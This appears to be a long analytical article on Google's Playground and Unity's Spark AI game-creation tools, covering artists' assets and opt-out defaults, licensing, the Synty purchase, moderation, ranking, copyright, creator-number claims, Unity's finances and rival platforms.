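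The critics also questioned whether Unity was solving a real problem. Bromberg called games the last major entertainment that "nearly everyone consumes but almost nobody creates". Plunkett replied that he listens to music every day without ever having recorded an album, and named Roblox and Nintendo's *Game Builder Garage* among the existing tools for beginners. Cook cited 1.85 million games on the independent games site itch.io, and roughly 9 billion uploads to Roblox before a purge removed most of them. These figures don't give the number of creators, because one person can upload many games and many of the games may be barely started. They are still hard to reconcile with "almost nobody", and they suggest that young people with little training were making games in large numbers before Spark, though Spark may make the work easier or better-looking.

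The games support Bromberg's case better on method than on results. In Unity's own showcase, Mari and Theo refined *Space Corridor* step by step rather than generating it in one go. They changed the enemies, asked for a lighting tool and tested the game as they worked. But the game they declared ready was still unrefined. It had a drone that ignored gunfire, and nothing in Walker's description distinguishes it from many older shooters.

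People who weren't in the trailer have begun to make games with the beta. One is *SparkShmup2026*, a shoot-'em-up, or game about blasting waves of enemies. Its page on Unity's publishing site, Unity Play, is labelled "Beta" and "Created with AI", and it had three plays in early December. Its maker, a user called AdvancedTech, described it as fully AI-generated and told readers not to ask questions. That sounds more like a quick experiment than the patient work Bromberg has in mind, though the maker may have been joking. "Fully AI-generated" also fits poorly with Unity's account of art by human artists, unless the maker meant only that the AI had put the parts together. One game from the first days of a test is too little to show what most people will do with Spark.

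## How Unity Spark uses artists' work

In the launch post, which Takahashi quoted, Bromberg wrote of Spark that it "all begins with the game art", and he promised thousands of assets made by artists in Unity's community. So someone who asks Spark for an alien will probably get a model that an artist built, perhaps years ago, to sell to game developers, and that artist may not know that Spark offers it.

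### How a stored asset reaches a game

Unity does not appear to have explained how Spark chooses an asset. In the *Space Corridor* trailer, Spark suggests art and the user clicks to add it, so the user has at least some say in the choice.

The search might work like Asset Library, which Unity released in open beta for its main editor on 23 November. Indie Tooling's *Unity and Unreal now let AI agents into your asset library* (2026) describes the tool. A developer searches for a single asset and drags it into the scene, and Asset Library downloads only the files that asset needs. Before, a developer who wanted one barrel might have had to import a pack of 400 files. Asset Library also lists facts that the Asset Store's pages never showed, such as how many triangles a model has and whether it has a skeleton for animation.

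AI coding agents can use a version of Asset Library through typed commands. An agent can search for any asset, free or paid, but has no command for buying one. It can import only free assets and those in packs the developer already owns.

There is no evidence that Spark runs on Asset Library, but it needs much the same things: single assets instead of whole packs, and facts about them that software can read. A request for a walking alien might go like this, with invented numbers:

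1. The AI turns the request into a search for humanoid science-fiction aliens, and the catalogue returns 40 models.
2. Spark drops 15 that have no skeleton, because they couldn't walk, and another 10 that have too much detail for a phone to draw.
3. The AI ranks the other 15 by how well they suit the corridor and shows the user the best few.
4. The user picks one, and Spark copies its files into the project.
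5. Spark stands the alien on the floor, gives it an invisible shape that shots can hit, and attaches a walking animation and some rules.

The last step can go wrong even with excellent art. Some 3D modelling programs measure in centimetres and others in metres, so one artist's alien can be a hundred times too big beside another artist's soldier. Spark has to correct the scale and choose where in the corridor to place the alien, which no catalogue entry specifies.

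If most users accept one of the first few suggestions, the search ranking largely determines whose work appears in Spark games. A good pack that an artist labelled carelessly in 2015 might never appear in the results.

### Fetching, generating and training

When Spark fetches an asset, the artist's own model goes into the game, whereas a picture that Playground generates is not a copy of a file an artist put on sale.

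Training happens earlier, when a company runs a large number of existing works through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it can produce similar things. The finished model doesn't normally store the works as files, so it is hard to tell which artists contributed to a particular picture, or how much. Unity can quickly remove an alien from a catalogue, but removing its influence from a trained model may mean training the model again.

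Unity clearly believes it may fetch publishers' assets for Spark, since it included many of them without asking first. There is less evidence on the other two uses. Bromberg described people building with existing assets, and Mobilegamer.biz described the beta the same way. Neither account rules out that Spark also generates some art, for example when the store has nothing suitable. A description of Spark fetching assets is also not a promise not to train on them.

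It is unclear whether the Asset Store Publisher Agreement, the contract between Unity and the people who sell on the store, lets Unity train models on the store's art. This agreement is the most important document on the question, because the licence that customers receive covers only what customers may do with an asset.

Publishers have little power to rule out generative AI use on their own. Under Unity's *Asset Store Submission Guidelines*, a publisher who wants to add licence terms needs Unity's written agreement before the asset goes on sale, so an artist who wanted a clause against generative AI would have to ask Unity for it. Even if Unity agreed, a clause in the customer licence might restrict only customers, not Unity.

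### The October dispute

Kerr (2026) reported in *Unity opting Asset Store creators into new generative AI platform by default* on 12 October, five days after the launch, that publishers had to exclude individual assets and packages by hand to keep their work out of Spark. Luka Lescuyer, who developed the game *Squeakross: Home Squeak*, had warned about this on Bluesky. Kerr also quoted a creator who opposed AI and would never use Spark: "I am not okay with them using my assets for this."

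The creator did not want to supply an AI product at all, so this objection would remain even if Unity paid better and never trained a model on anyone's art.

The default matters because many people never change it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 publishers sell on the store, that 300 of them would refuse if Unity asked, and that only half of any group hears about Spark and acts on it. If Unity includes everyone by default, 150 publishers opt out and Spark keeps the work of 850, including 150 who would have refused. If Unity asks first, half of the 700 willing publishers sign up and Spark has the work of 350. This is why a company with a new product would prefer to include everyone by default, though doing so leaves some artists in against their wishes.

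Unity can reasonably defend this use because publishers put their assets on the store so that people would make games with them in Unity, and Spark games run on Unity's engine. Some publishers will also welcome the extra audience. But an artist who uploaded a pack ten years ago agreed to sell it to developers and could hardly have anticipated Spark. Artists who have since left the business are the least likely to see a notice about it. I'd be more persuaded if Unity applied this defence only to publishers who had seen the terms for Spark and kept selling.

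Opting out also takes work. A publisher can exclude three packs in minutes, but excluding several hundred would take longer unless Unity provides a single switch for the whole catalogue. It is unclear what happens to a Spark game that already contains an asset when the publisher withdraws that asset. Removing it could break the game, but keeping it would leave the artist's work in use after the opt-out.

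Unity seems to have kept the default. The Hungarian site VideoGamers still described it as current on 19 November in *60 ezer szögletes figura, egyetlen promptmező* (2026; roughly, "60,000 blocky figures, one prompt box"). This is weak evidence, because the site was relying on Vertical Slice, the publication Kerr writes for. Asset Library also leaves it to publishers to opt out, so Unity was still comfortable with that approach in late November. It is unclear whether Unity ever answered the critics publicly or how many publishers withdrew their work.

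### Payment and licences

Unity's *tutorial how to publish and make money on the asset store* (2012) gives the publisher's share of an ordinary sale as 70 per cent, so a publisher would earn $28 from a $40 pack. The rate may have changed since then.

It is still unknown whether Unity pays publishers when Spark uses their work, or how. The ordinary rate would be awkward to apply, because the store sells packs and Spark users want single items. If each prop in a $40 pack of 400 counted equally, it would be worth 10 cents, and the publisher's share would be 7 cents. Spark users would have to add 400 props to their games before the publisher earned as much as from one sale of the pack. Unity could instead set aside a pool of money and divide it according to use, as music streaming services do, but then a publisher's income would depend heavily on Spark's search ranking.

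Artists could lose money if Spark pays little and people who would have bought their asset packs use Spark instead. The loss may be small at first, because few of the beginners Spark is meant for would have bought a pack. It could grow if small studios, which do buy packs, began using Spark for early versions of their games.

The licence is uncertain for a similar reason. Unity tells Asset Store customers that each asset's publisher licenses it to them directly, normally on Unity's standard terms. The store labels the exceptions, including "Restricted Assets", which typically contain open-source parts with limits on distribution. Indie Tooling explains that under the standard terms, a customer can install ordinary art on any number of their own computers. Scripts and editor add-ons need a licence for each user, who can install them on at most two computers. A licence for a pack covers every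 asset in it.

These rules suit a developer who buys files and keeps them. A Spark user clicks on a soldier in a browser and may never buy or download anything, so it isn't clear that they get the same licence. Unity could automatically grant them the standard licence, or a narrower one that covers only games made and played through Spark. Under the narrower licence, a creator could own everything original in a game but have no right to use the soldier elsewhere. Anyone who hopes to sell a Spark game should list the assets in it and check the terms for each before spending months on it. The artist credits should make it easier to list them.

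### The purchase of Synty

On 16 November, at its Unite conference in Tokyo, Unity announced that it had bought Synty Studios for an undisclosed price. Indie Tooling's *Unity bought Synty. Here's what happens to your POLYGON packs* (2026) gives the fullest account of the deal. Synty's two founders started the New Zealand company in 2014, when they made an asset pack in a weekend and sold it on the Unity Asset Store. Its best-known range, POLYGON, has since appeared in games such as *Dispatch* and *Tabletop Tavern*.

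Kerr put the studio Synty's output at over 70,000 assets, while Unity's figure, according to VideoGamers, is more than 60,000. The companies may have counted different things, for example everything Synty has ever made and only what is now on sale.

POLYGON models are "low-poly", meaning that the artist builds each one from relatively few triangles, so it looks blocky and toy-like. Such simple models suit browser games. If a detailed alien has 60,000 triangles and a simple one has 2,000, a scene with 30 detailed aliens has 1.8 million triangles, while the same scene with simple aliens has 60,000. An older phone might draw the detailed scene too slowly but draw the simple one easily. Simple models also tend to be smaller to download.

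Unity presented Synty as one of the first big sources of art for Spark, and said users could mix Synty's models with other publishers' packs. Unity planned to offer Synty's existing and future work from the closed beta onwards. Mike Clephane, one of Synty's founders, said the studio could reach a new generation of creators through Spark while continuing to build the worlds and characters its customers already use.

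VideoGamers suggested two further motives. A tool that works from prompts needs plenty of good art in a consistent style, and art made by people might reduce many artists' distrust of generative AI. The first is convincing, because a realistic soldier fighting a cartoon alien looks like a mistake, and Spark can avoid that by taking both from Synty. The second is more doubtful, because the creator Kerr quoted objected to supplying an AI product, and including other people's handmade art in Spark doesn't address that objection.

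Owning Synty also appears to give Unity control over whether its assets stay in Spark, though Unity did not list this among its reasons for the purchase. Other publishers can withdraw their assets, but Unity can keep Synty's there for as long as it wants. The purchase therefore weakens the practical case for including other publishers' assets by default. In October, Spark might have opened with very little art if Unity had waited for publishers to sign up. With Synty's library, Unity could ask other publishers first and still give users tens of thousands of assets.

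Little changes immediately for Synty's existing customers. The brand, the art style and the Synty Store continue, free assets stay free, and most of the artists are moving to Unity. The risks concern future packs and prices.

| Customer | What continues | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of packs bought outright | Their existing licences | Prices of new packs |
| Unity developers | Packs and ways of working | Many more games with the same art |
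| Developers on Unreal, a rival engine | Support for packs that have it today | Whether new packs include Unreal versions |
| Developers on Godot, a free engine | Support for packs that have it today | Many packs still list only Unity and Unreal |
| Synty Pass subscribers | The subscription and its terms | The price, which Unity now sets |

Unity promised "plenty of notice" before changing which engines Synty supports, but that does not commit it to keep supporting the current ones. VideoGamers reported that Unity had no plans to change prices for now, and Indie Tooling pointed out that Unity had given no guarantee for the Pass.

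Subscribers have the most at stake because their rights depend on continuing to pay. When a subscription ends, they can't use Synty's assets in a new project. They can fix small bugs in an existing game, but they need an active subscription to develop it substantially. A studio that plans to add to its game for five years would therefore have to accept any price increases during that time. These terms date from before the purchase, but Unity now controls the price.

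The Pass also forbids subscribers from using Synty's assets to develop or feed generative AI. Unity can put the same assets into Spark because it owns them, and a licence that an owner grants to customers doesn't bind the owner. For subscribers, the word "feed" could make the ban quite broad. Training a model on Synty's aliens would clearly break it. Asking a coding agent to move an alien into a scene might be allowed if the agent only handles the file's name, but sending the model a picture of the alien to check the result might break the ban.

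## How games are published, screened and found

After making a game in Playground, a user can keep it private, send a link to friends, or publish it in Playground Explore, the site's public gallery. Newsroom America lists these options in *Google Launches Playground, a No-Code Platform for Building Custom Games* (2026), its summary of Google's launch post.

Google seems to expect many games to spread by link. It opened Playground in India on 1 December, so the "select countries" on its product page referred to a real restriction. In *Introducing Playground in India*, Swamy (2026) promoted sharing links in group chats and challenging friends on leaderboards. Of the eight games on the product page, only *Snooze Jump* has a link containing a "share token", a random-looking code of 32 letters and digits. Playground may use these codes to open games that aren't in the gallery. The codes are too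 long to guess, but anyone who receives one in a group chat can forward it.

### Safety screening and reports

Google screens published games for safety, and players can report a game they think breaks the rules. The rules are Community Guidelines written for Playground, according to HelenTech's *Google、プロンプトでゲームを作れる実験的プラットフォーム「Playground」を発表。米国で提供開始* (2026; roughly, "Google announces Playground, an experimental platform for making games with prompts").

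It is less certain that Google screens games shared only by link. Mobilegamer.biz wrote that all games are screened, but Newsroom America and HelenTech wrote that all *published* games are. The narrower version is probably right, since both accounts follow Google's post closely. If so, a game could be shared in several group chats with no check beyond any filters Google applies while it is being made.

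The launch accounts don't explain whether software or people screen the games, or how long screening takes. Google's help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the company generally uses both automated systems and human review to find misuse of its AI products. Playground probably works similarly, because people could hardly play through every game if the site became popular.

A game is harder to screen than a picture. If someone put an obscene drawing on the highest cloud in *Snooze Jump*, a reviewer who couldn't reach that cloud would never see it. Playground games are almost certainly stored programs, so software can search all the text and pictures in their files without playing them, but it may miss a slur that the program assembles from single letters during play. Google also can't reject all violence, since its product page lists "Arcade Shooter" as a genre. Its screening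 has to distinguish a cartoon tank battle from a game that re-enacts a real massacre, even though the code for the two could be nearly identical.

Even an accurate screen would reject many harmless games. Suppose people submit 10,000 games and 100 of them break the rules. A screen that catches 95 per cent of the bad games and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the good ones would reject 95 bad games and 198 good ones, so about two-thirds of the rejected games would be harmless.

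The launch accounts don't cover what happens next, which matters a great deal to those creators. Google might give a reason, let the creator fix and resubmit the game, or offer an appeal. It might also leave the game playable in private or remove it altogether. For anyone planning to put weeks into a game, it's worth reading the Community Guidelines on the Playground site first.

Player reports can catch bad games that the screening misses, but only if enough people play them. If one player in a hundred reports a bad game, a game with 20 plays has an 82 per cent chance of getting no reports. With 500 plays, the chance is under 1 per cent. Reports also help if a creator changes a game after it has passed screening. Google could screen each new version, but the launch accounts don't mention this.

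### How the gallery chooses what to show

Google uses players' ratings and play activity to decide which games to feature in the gallery. It says it aims to show games that are "fresh, creative, and fun", according to Mobilegamer.biz. Google does not appear to have published how it combines the two signals.

The ranking formula makes a big difference to new games. Suppose one game has 10 plays and 9 likes, and another has 1,000 plays and 850 likes. Ranking by likes per play puts the first game ahead, with 90 per cent against 85, although its nine likes could all come from the creator's friends. A common remedy is to add, say, 100 imaginary plays and 50 imaginary likes to every game. The first game then scores 59 out of 110, or 54 per cent, and the second scores 900 out of 1,100, or 82 per cent. But a good game with no plays then starts near the bottom, and it will stay there unless the gallery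 deliberately shows some new games to players.

"Fresh" could refer to that kind of help for newcomers, or mean original. It is hard to judge originality from ratings and play counts, since many people may enjoy a close copy of a game they already like. Play counts can also favour some genres. If every restart counts as a play, someone who falls off a cloud every 20 seconds adds 15 plays to *Snooze Jump* in five minutes, while someone answering trivia questions for the same time might add one.

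Most games will probably get very few plays whatever the formula. Suppose the gallery has 100,000 games and 10 million plays a month, and the top 1,000 games get 80 per cent of the plays. Those games would average 8,000 plays each, and the other 99,000 would average about 20. That is too few for player reports to work well.

### Profiles, leaderboards and multiplayer

A Google Play Games profile lets a user choose a public name, like games and follow creators. Gangwar noted that followers can keep up with a creator's new releases. Creators can therefore reach these players without relying on the ranking, though players first have to find and like one of a creator's games before following them.

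Early creators may not have been trying to build a following. Google Labs shows games by eight creators on the product page, and five of them have names that look computer-generated, such as FoolhardyDonkey129 and DeliciousBacon01. People hoping to become known would probably have chosen different names.

Leaderboards suit a site full of short games because they give friends a reason to replay one. They are easy to cheat on if the player's device calculates the score, since a determined player can alter a program running in their browser. Google could reduce cheating by rejecting impossible scores, such as a two-second climb in *Snooze Jump*. Changes by a game's creator are harder to handle. If *Snooze Jump* gained a double jump, new players could beat every old record with less skill, and the fair solution would be to start a new leaderboard.

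Multiplayer works only in some genres, and all eight games on the product page are labelled single-player. The companies have promised automatic matchmaking with strangers, which needs a steady supply of players. A game with 1,000 plays a day, spread evenly, gets a new player about every 86 seconds, which is a tolerable wait for a two-player match. In a six-player match, the first player would wait more than seven minutes for the other five, and many people would leave before then. Friends who open a link together avoid this wait, so multiplayer in all but the most popular Playground games will probably depend on people sharing links in group chats.

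### Who owns a game, and what its creator can do with it

Under Google's general terms of service, as revised in May 2024, users keep the rights in their own content, and Google does not claim ownership of original content that its services generate for them. Users give Google a licence to host, copy, display and adapt their content to run and improve its services. Playground may have additional terms, but under the general terms the creator of *Snooze Jump* owns any rights that exist in the game.

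The creator may own less of the game than they expect. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over an AI's output to make them its author. The creator would still own a story they wrote for *Snooze Jump*, and might own a creative arrangement of its parts. But a cloud drawn by Nano Banana from a one-line request probably has no copyright owner. If someone else copied the clouds, the creator might have no legal way to stop them, even though Google makes no claim to the pictures.

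The joint release and the launch coverage mention no way for creators to earn money, whether from sales, advertising or payments by Google. The companies wrote that the partnership would give creators a big push in bringing their work to market, but the help they described is publicity and easy publishing. The safest assumption for now is that a popular Playground game will earn its creator nothing.

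Creators would need a copy of the game to sell it elsewhere. The launch accounts don't mention an export feature, and private storage, links and the gallery all keep the game on Google's site. Playground is an experiment that Google could change or close, so creators risk losing their games. They can save their prompts, but the same prompts might not produce the same game again.

### Copied games and characters

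Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars people from using the company's AI to produce content that violates others' rights, including intellectual property rights. For games, it is hard to decide which kinds of copying violate those rights.

In the United States, copyright does not protect the idea or rules of a game, but it can protect the way a game looks and sounds. When the owner of *Tetris* sued the maker of a close imitation, a federal court ruled in 2012 that the imitation was unlawful because it copied details such as the look of the pieces and the dimensions of the playing field. The court also said that anyone could make a game about fitting falling blocks together. By the same reasoning, anyone can make a game about jumping up through clouds, but they can't use Nintendo's Mario as the character.

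Automated screening is likely to be much better at spotting Mario than a level copied from a little-known independent game. Image-recognition software is good at identifying famous characters, but few people besides the developer would recognise the level, so small developers will have to find many of the copies themselves. They could ask Google to remove a copy through the product page's link for reporting legal issues, which is separate from the link for general feedback.

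Google has published stricter rules for YouTube Playables, its collection of simple web games. Every game must have fully cleared rights to any third-party intellectual property, trademarks, music and personal likenesses. A professional publisher can meet that condition, but many Playground users won't know what clearing rights involves, and they may not know where the AI's ideas came from.

The documented cases of copying come from Project Genie, Google's world-model tool, rather than from Playground. Video Games Chronicle's *Google rolls out prototype of Project Genie* reported that some users posted videos of worlds with copyrighted characters soon after the tool's release in January. Creative Bloq described worlds in the style of *Mario* and *Zelda* and saw few controls on what people could make. This happened while Project Genie had only a small group of users, who paid $250 a month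 and were limited to 60 seconds per visit.

Playground has more users and keeps their games, so people could go on playing a copied game for months. However, Google checks games before they enter the gallery, and it has had since January to learn from Project Genie. The launch reports describe no copied or harmful Playground games, but they were written on the day the gallery opened. The closest thing to a copy on the product page is *Truth Ninja*, whose title looks like a pun on the fruit-slicing game *Fruit Ninja*, but it is a trivia game about protecting a temple.

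### Millions of creators and billions of players

The most widely quoted figures come from the joint release. A Bloomberg report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Google, Unity Launch Platform To Create Video Games From Prompts* (2026), applied them to Playground, quoting the companies as writing that the platform will "put game creation in the hands of millions of new creators" and reach billions of players. In the release, that sentence describes the combined platform with Unity's technology, which was not yet available.

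This is best read as a goal, because the companies gave no date or method, even though "will" makes it sound like a forecast. In its Japanese text, Unity Japan promises that millions of new creators will become *able* to make games. That is a weaker claim, because Google could meet it by giving millions of people access even if few of them used it.

MediaPost's headline put "Tens Of Millions" of creators in quotation marks, but the phrase is not in the joint release, and Li quoted Google's own goal for Playground without any number. An executive may have used the phrase elsewhere, but its origin is unclear.

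The table shows what share of three groups these numbers would represent. "Millions" means at least two million and "tens of millions" at least 20 million, with ten million in between. The United States has about 270 million adults. Google One, the subscription that determines who can create games, had 150 million subscribers in May 2025. According to the release, Google's products have billions of users, so the last column uses two billion, the lowest number that fits.

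| Creators | Share of US adults | Share of Google One subscribers | Share of Google's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 3.7% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| 20 million | 7.4% | 13% | 1% |

Ten million creators would be about one US adult in 27, which is a lot for an activity that takes some effort. Playground was open only in the United States when the companies announced the figures. India has roughly a billion adults, so ten million would be only about 0.8 per cent of adults in the two countries combined. It would also be a tiny share of Google's users, though few of them came to Google for games.

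Existing creator counts are a better comparison, although the public ones are old. In their 2020 filings to go public, Unity reported about 1.5 million creators a month, and Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another, reported about seven million active developers. Ten million would be nearly seven times Unity's figure and 1.4 times Roblox's. Both companies may have grown since, and they counted different things. Roblox also lets children make games, which Playground does not.

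Given these numbers, it is quite plausible that two million people will make at least one Playground game, because Google can advertise it to so many people and a first attempt takes minutes. Two million people making games every month would be much more impressive, since that is more than Unity had in 2020, after 15 years in business. To reach twenty million a month, Playground would have to become one of the most popular creative tools in the world.

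Google still does not appear to have published any usage figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how widely Playground is used. The games' identification numbers don't reveal how many exist, because the eight on the product page range from about 16 quadrillion to 8.9 quintillion and are evidently random rather than sequential. If Google announces a number of creators, it will need to explain whether it counted everyone who typed a prompt, everyone who published a game, or only the people who came back to make another.

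## What the partners gain and who competes with them

Google and Unity don't appear to have disclosed any financial terms for their partnership. It is unclear whether either company pays the other, how they will share revenue from customers who use both products, or who pays for the AI when a Playground user opens Spark. It did emerge in November that the partnership is nonexclusive, according to *What Unity Software (U) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Williams, 2026), so Google can presumably work with another engine company, and Unity with another AI company.

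The reasons the companies gave in October were about users. Takahashi quoted their shared belief that AI can open game-making to anyone with an idea for a game. Press releases rarely explain how a company expects to make money, so the commercial motives have to be inferred from the products, Unity's accounts and what Unity told investors.

### Google's interest

Google's most direct gain is probably subscriptions, since Google One membership determines who can create games on Playground. If a million people each took out a $20-a-month plan because of Playground, Google would collect $240 million a year. That would add about 0.06 per cent to the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which was just over $400 billion in 2025, but it would equal more than a third of the annual revenue of Unity's engine business. Google can afford to treat game creation as an experiment for a long time, while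 Unity has much more at stake.

Playground also gives people a reason to use Google's text, image and music models together, which may matter more to Google than the fees. Someone who makes a birthday quiz for a friend learns what Gemini can do and may use it again for other things.

Google also gets a supply of games that it doesn't have to commission. It has promised to show good Playground games across its products, and it already has an outlet for simple web games in YouTube Playables. Mobilegamer.biz reported that YouTube had expanded Playables to over 50 markets by October. Google may want the games because they bring people back to its services, and it earns most of its money from advertising. This is an inference, because Google has not announced advertising in Playground or a plan to move its games to YouTube. The benefit would also depend on quality, since YouTube gains more from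 a few games that people replay than from many that nobody finishes.

Google's need for Unity is less obvious, since Playground already makes 3D games without it. Google probably wants to offer ambitious users Unity's large art library and the engine it has spent two decades developing, without having to build either itself.

Unity's biggest risk in the partnership seems to be that Google may soon no longer need its help. As Gemini gets better at writing games, Playground will be able to handle projects that now need Spark, and no published term requires Google to leave those users to Unity.

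### The January sell-off and Unity's reply

Unity had a reason to want a deal with Google in particular. On 29 January 2026 Google released Project Genie, its tool for generating explorable worlds, which Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) called "an experimental research prototype". The next day Unity's shares fell about 24 per cent, Roblox's about 13 per cent, and those of Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, about 8 per cent.

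The order of the falls makes sense. If people could get a playable world from an AI model alone, they would not need an engine, Unity's best-known product. Roblox would face a new rival for its building tools but would keep its players and their friendships. Take-Two would still own some of the most popular games in the world. The size of the falls is harder to justify from the product, which limited each visit to 60 seconds. Investors were presumably guessing at what its successors might do in five or ten years.

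Bromberg, Unity's chief executive, argued in a public reply that the output of world models is too unpredictable for games that have to behave the same way every time. He said developers could bring a generated scene into Unity and refine it there, so world models would help Unity's customers work faster rather than replace Unity.

Google's later choices support the first part of his reply. When Google launched a game maker for the public, it almost certainly used stored programs, and it chose an engine company as its partner. The second part has less evidence behind it, because Spark takes its art from the Asset Store and neither company has described feeding Genie's worlds into Spark.

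His reply also left out the threat from AI models that write code, which now looks closer. These models can make a small browser game without Unity, and Playground already does this. People who would once have learned Unity to make a first game may never open it, and Spark gives Unity something to offer them.

Unity is making a similar change for people who can already program. On 4 December, Haddick (2026) reported in *Unity Promises AI Vibecoding Tools That Would Let Anyone Make A Game* that Unity was promising AI tools that would let people make a game without opening its engine. These tools could keep Unity's technology in use when AI does most of the work. But developers often stay with an engine because they have spent years learning it, and someone who only talks to an AI agent could switch much more easily.

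### The market's response in October and November

Investors reacted mildly to the partnership. Early on 7 October, Unity's shares were up 4 per cent at $46.57, while Roblox's were down 4 per cent and Take-Two's were down 0.3 per cent (Moadel, 2026, *Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders*). The wider market fell slightly, with a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies down 0.4 per cent.

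These are premarket prices, not closing prices. Moadel's article refers to morning trading, but it came out at 9:11 a.m. in New York, 19 minutes before the stock exchange opened. Few shares change hands at that hour, and prices jump around. The article's own summary puts Unity's gain at 3 per cent, while Sina's *谷歌联手 Unity (U.US)打造新一代游戏平台* (2026; roughly, "Google joins Unity to build a new generation of game platform") put it at nearly 6 per cent before the market opened. Both sources report a gain, but its exact size means little.

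| Date | Event | Unity | Roblox | Take-Two | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Day after Project Genie's release | −24% | −13% | −8% | Close |
| 7 October | Google and Unity's partnership | +3% to +6% | −4% | −0.3% | Before the market opened |
| 5 November | Unity's quarterly results | +13% | Not reported | +2% | First half-hour of trading |

Moadel attributed the share price moves to investors sorting the companies by who owns the relationship with creators. Roblox has both the building tools and the place where people play, so a free tool with Google's reach would compete with its core business. This is plausible, but it is one writer's interpretation of a few hours of share prices. Playground is also open only to adults so far, while Roblox has a large audience of children and teenagers.

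Moadel also suggested that Spark, as the paid step up from a free tool, could help Unity's slower-growing engine business grow faster. It was uncertain whether Playground would count as free or Spark would be paid, because creating games on Playground depends on Google One membership and Unity had not announced a price for Spark.

Unity's shares rose much further on 5 November, when it published its July to September results. They were up 13 per cent shortly after trading began, according to Moadel's *Unity Jumps 13% on First GAAP Profit Since IPO* (2026), and StockStory's *Unity (NYSE:U) reports upbeat Q3 2026, stock jumps 22.8%* (2026) reported a larger gain for the same day. AppLovin, a rival in mobile advertising, rose 31 per cent that morning. Investors seem to have cared far more about advertising than about Spark.

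### Where Unity's money comes from

Unity made a profit of $122 million in the quarter, its first since it went public in 2020. It had lost $127 million in the same quarter a year earlier. Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity posts first profit since its IPO as Vector grows 126%* (2026) reports that $457 million of the $622 million in revenue came from Grow, Unity's advertising division, and $165 million came from Create, the division that includes the engine. Advertising brought in about 73 per cent of revenue. Williams's figure is 69 per cent because it excludes two advertising and publishing businesses that Unity has closed or sold.

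Despite one good quarter, Unity lost $248 million over the first nine months of 2026, including a $270.5 million write-down of assets such as acquired technology. Without the write-down, and ignoring tax, it would have made about $22 million. The loss came from the first quarter, when Unity (2026) reported losing $347 million.

The growth came from Vector, Unity's AI system for choosing which advertisement to show each player. A typical advertiser is a games company that wants people to install its game. Vector estimates how likely each player is to install it and how much they might then spend, and the advertiser pays for the players it gains. Vector's revenue was 126 per cent higher than a year earlier. Bromberg said this came mainly from more installs and more valuable players, not simply from Unity taking a bigger cut.

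Create grew by only 8 per cent. Unity's finance chief, Jarrod Yahes, expected growth of about 9 per cent for the full year and similar rates afterwards, mostly from earning more per user. If Unity expected Spark to bring in a lot of subscription money soon, this forecast would probably have been higher. Some of Spark's income could be counted as advertising revenue instead, but Unity was not promising investors a quick rise in revenue.

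### What Unity told investors about Spark

On the November call, Unity said that it would start Spark's closed beta in 2026 and launch the product fully in 2027. The beta had started by 2 December. The 2027 launch date means that "later this year" in the October release referred only to the beta.

Unity had still not set prices. Yahes described a mix of free and paid subscriptions, usage charges, and advertising, and mentioned possible income from Asset Store content. Usage charges could discourage the patient polishing Bromberg wants, because a creator who pays for each attempt has a reason to stop at the first version that works.

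Spark would need a very large audience for subscriptions to add much to Unity's revenue. If a million people used Spark each month and 3 per cent of them paid $15 a month, Unity would collect $5.4 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Create's revenue. To add 10 per cent to Create's revenue at the same rates, Spark would need about 12 million monthly users.

Advertising inside Spark games has the same problem. At an assumed $5 per thousand views, a game with 20,000 views would earn $100, before Unity shared any of it with the creator. Players would have to see more than 900 million advertisements in a quarter to add 1 per cent to Grow's revenue. It is also unclear who would sell the advertisements when a Spark game runs on Playground. Unity has an advertising network, but Google owns Playground and is one of the largest sellers of advertising in the world.

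Bromberg also told investors that Unity would benefit indirectly. He argued that if games become easier to make, more developers will release more of them, players will have more trouble finding any particular one, and developers will buy more advertising to get noticed. Unity (2025) had already linked easier game-making to demand for Vector on an earnings call eleven months before the Google announcement. In November, Bromberg cited as evidence a 25 per cent rise in Unity's daily active users since early August, when the company opened its development tools to AI coding agents.

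The argument works for professional studios but much less well for Spark's users. A studio that earns $3 from each new player can spend $2 on advertising to attract one, and if AI helps it release twice as many games, it may buy twice as many advertisements. Someone who makes a free browser game for friends earns nothing from a new player and has no reason to pay for one. The 25 per cent rise doesn't show that Spark's users will buy advertisements, because it came before people outside Unity could use Spark. Bromberg's case for Spark therefore depends on some hobbyists later making games that earn money, or on Spark games attracting enough players to show advertisements to.

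### Rival tools

Several large companies want their existing audiences to make games for one another. The table compares these companies' tools with Playground, Spark and an older Google project.

| Product | What users make | Where the games run | How creators earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Playground | 2D and 3D games from prompts | Browsers on phones and PCs | No payments announced |
| Unity Spark | Games from prompts and Asset Store art | Browsers, through Playground or Unity Play | No payments announced |
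| Meta's Horizon Create | Games from prompts | Facebook and Instagram | Unclear |
| Roblox Studio | 3D games, mostly multiplayer, with AI help | The Roblox app on phones, PCs and consoles | A share of what players spend |
| YouTube's Playables Builder | Small games from text, image or video prompts | YouTube, in its app or on desktop | Unclear |
| Google's Game Builder (2019) | 3D games from cards and optional code | Windows and Mac, through Steam | None mentioned at launch |

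Meta's Horizon Create is the closest match to Playground. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced it shortly before Playground opened. The app will let people make a game from a prompt and publish it on both networks. As of October it had no launch date, so Google had a head start. But Playground depends heavily on people sending links to their friends, and many of them would do that on Meta's networks. If a game opens inside an Instagram conversation, the friend doesn't have to visit another site to play it.

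Roblox is the established competitor. Creators build in Roblox Studio, a free program for PCs and Macs that is much harder to learn than a chat box. Roblox has been adding AI to Studio, including an assistant that writes code and edits scenes on request and a model called Cube that generates 3D objects from descriptions. It has also tested generating working objects, such as a car that a player can drive. These tools help someone build parts of a game, whereas Playground and Spark try to return a whole game from the first prompt.

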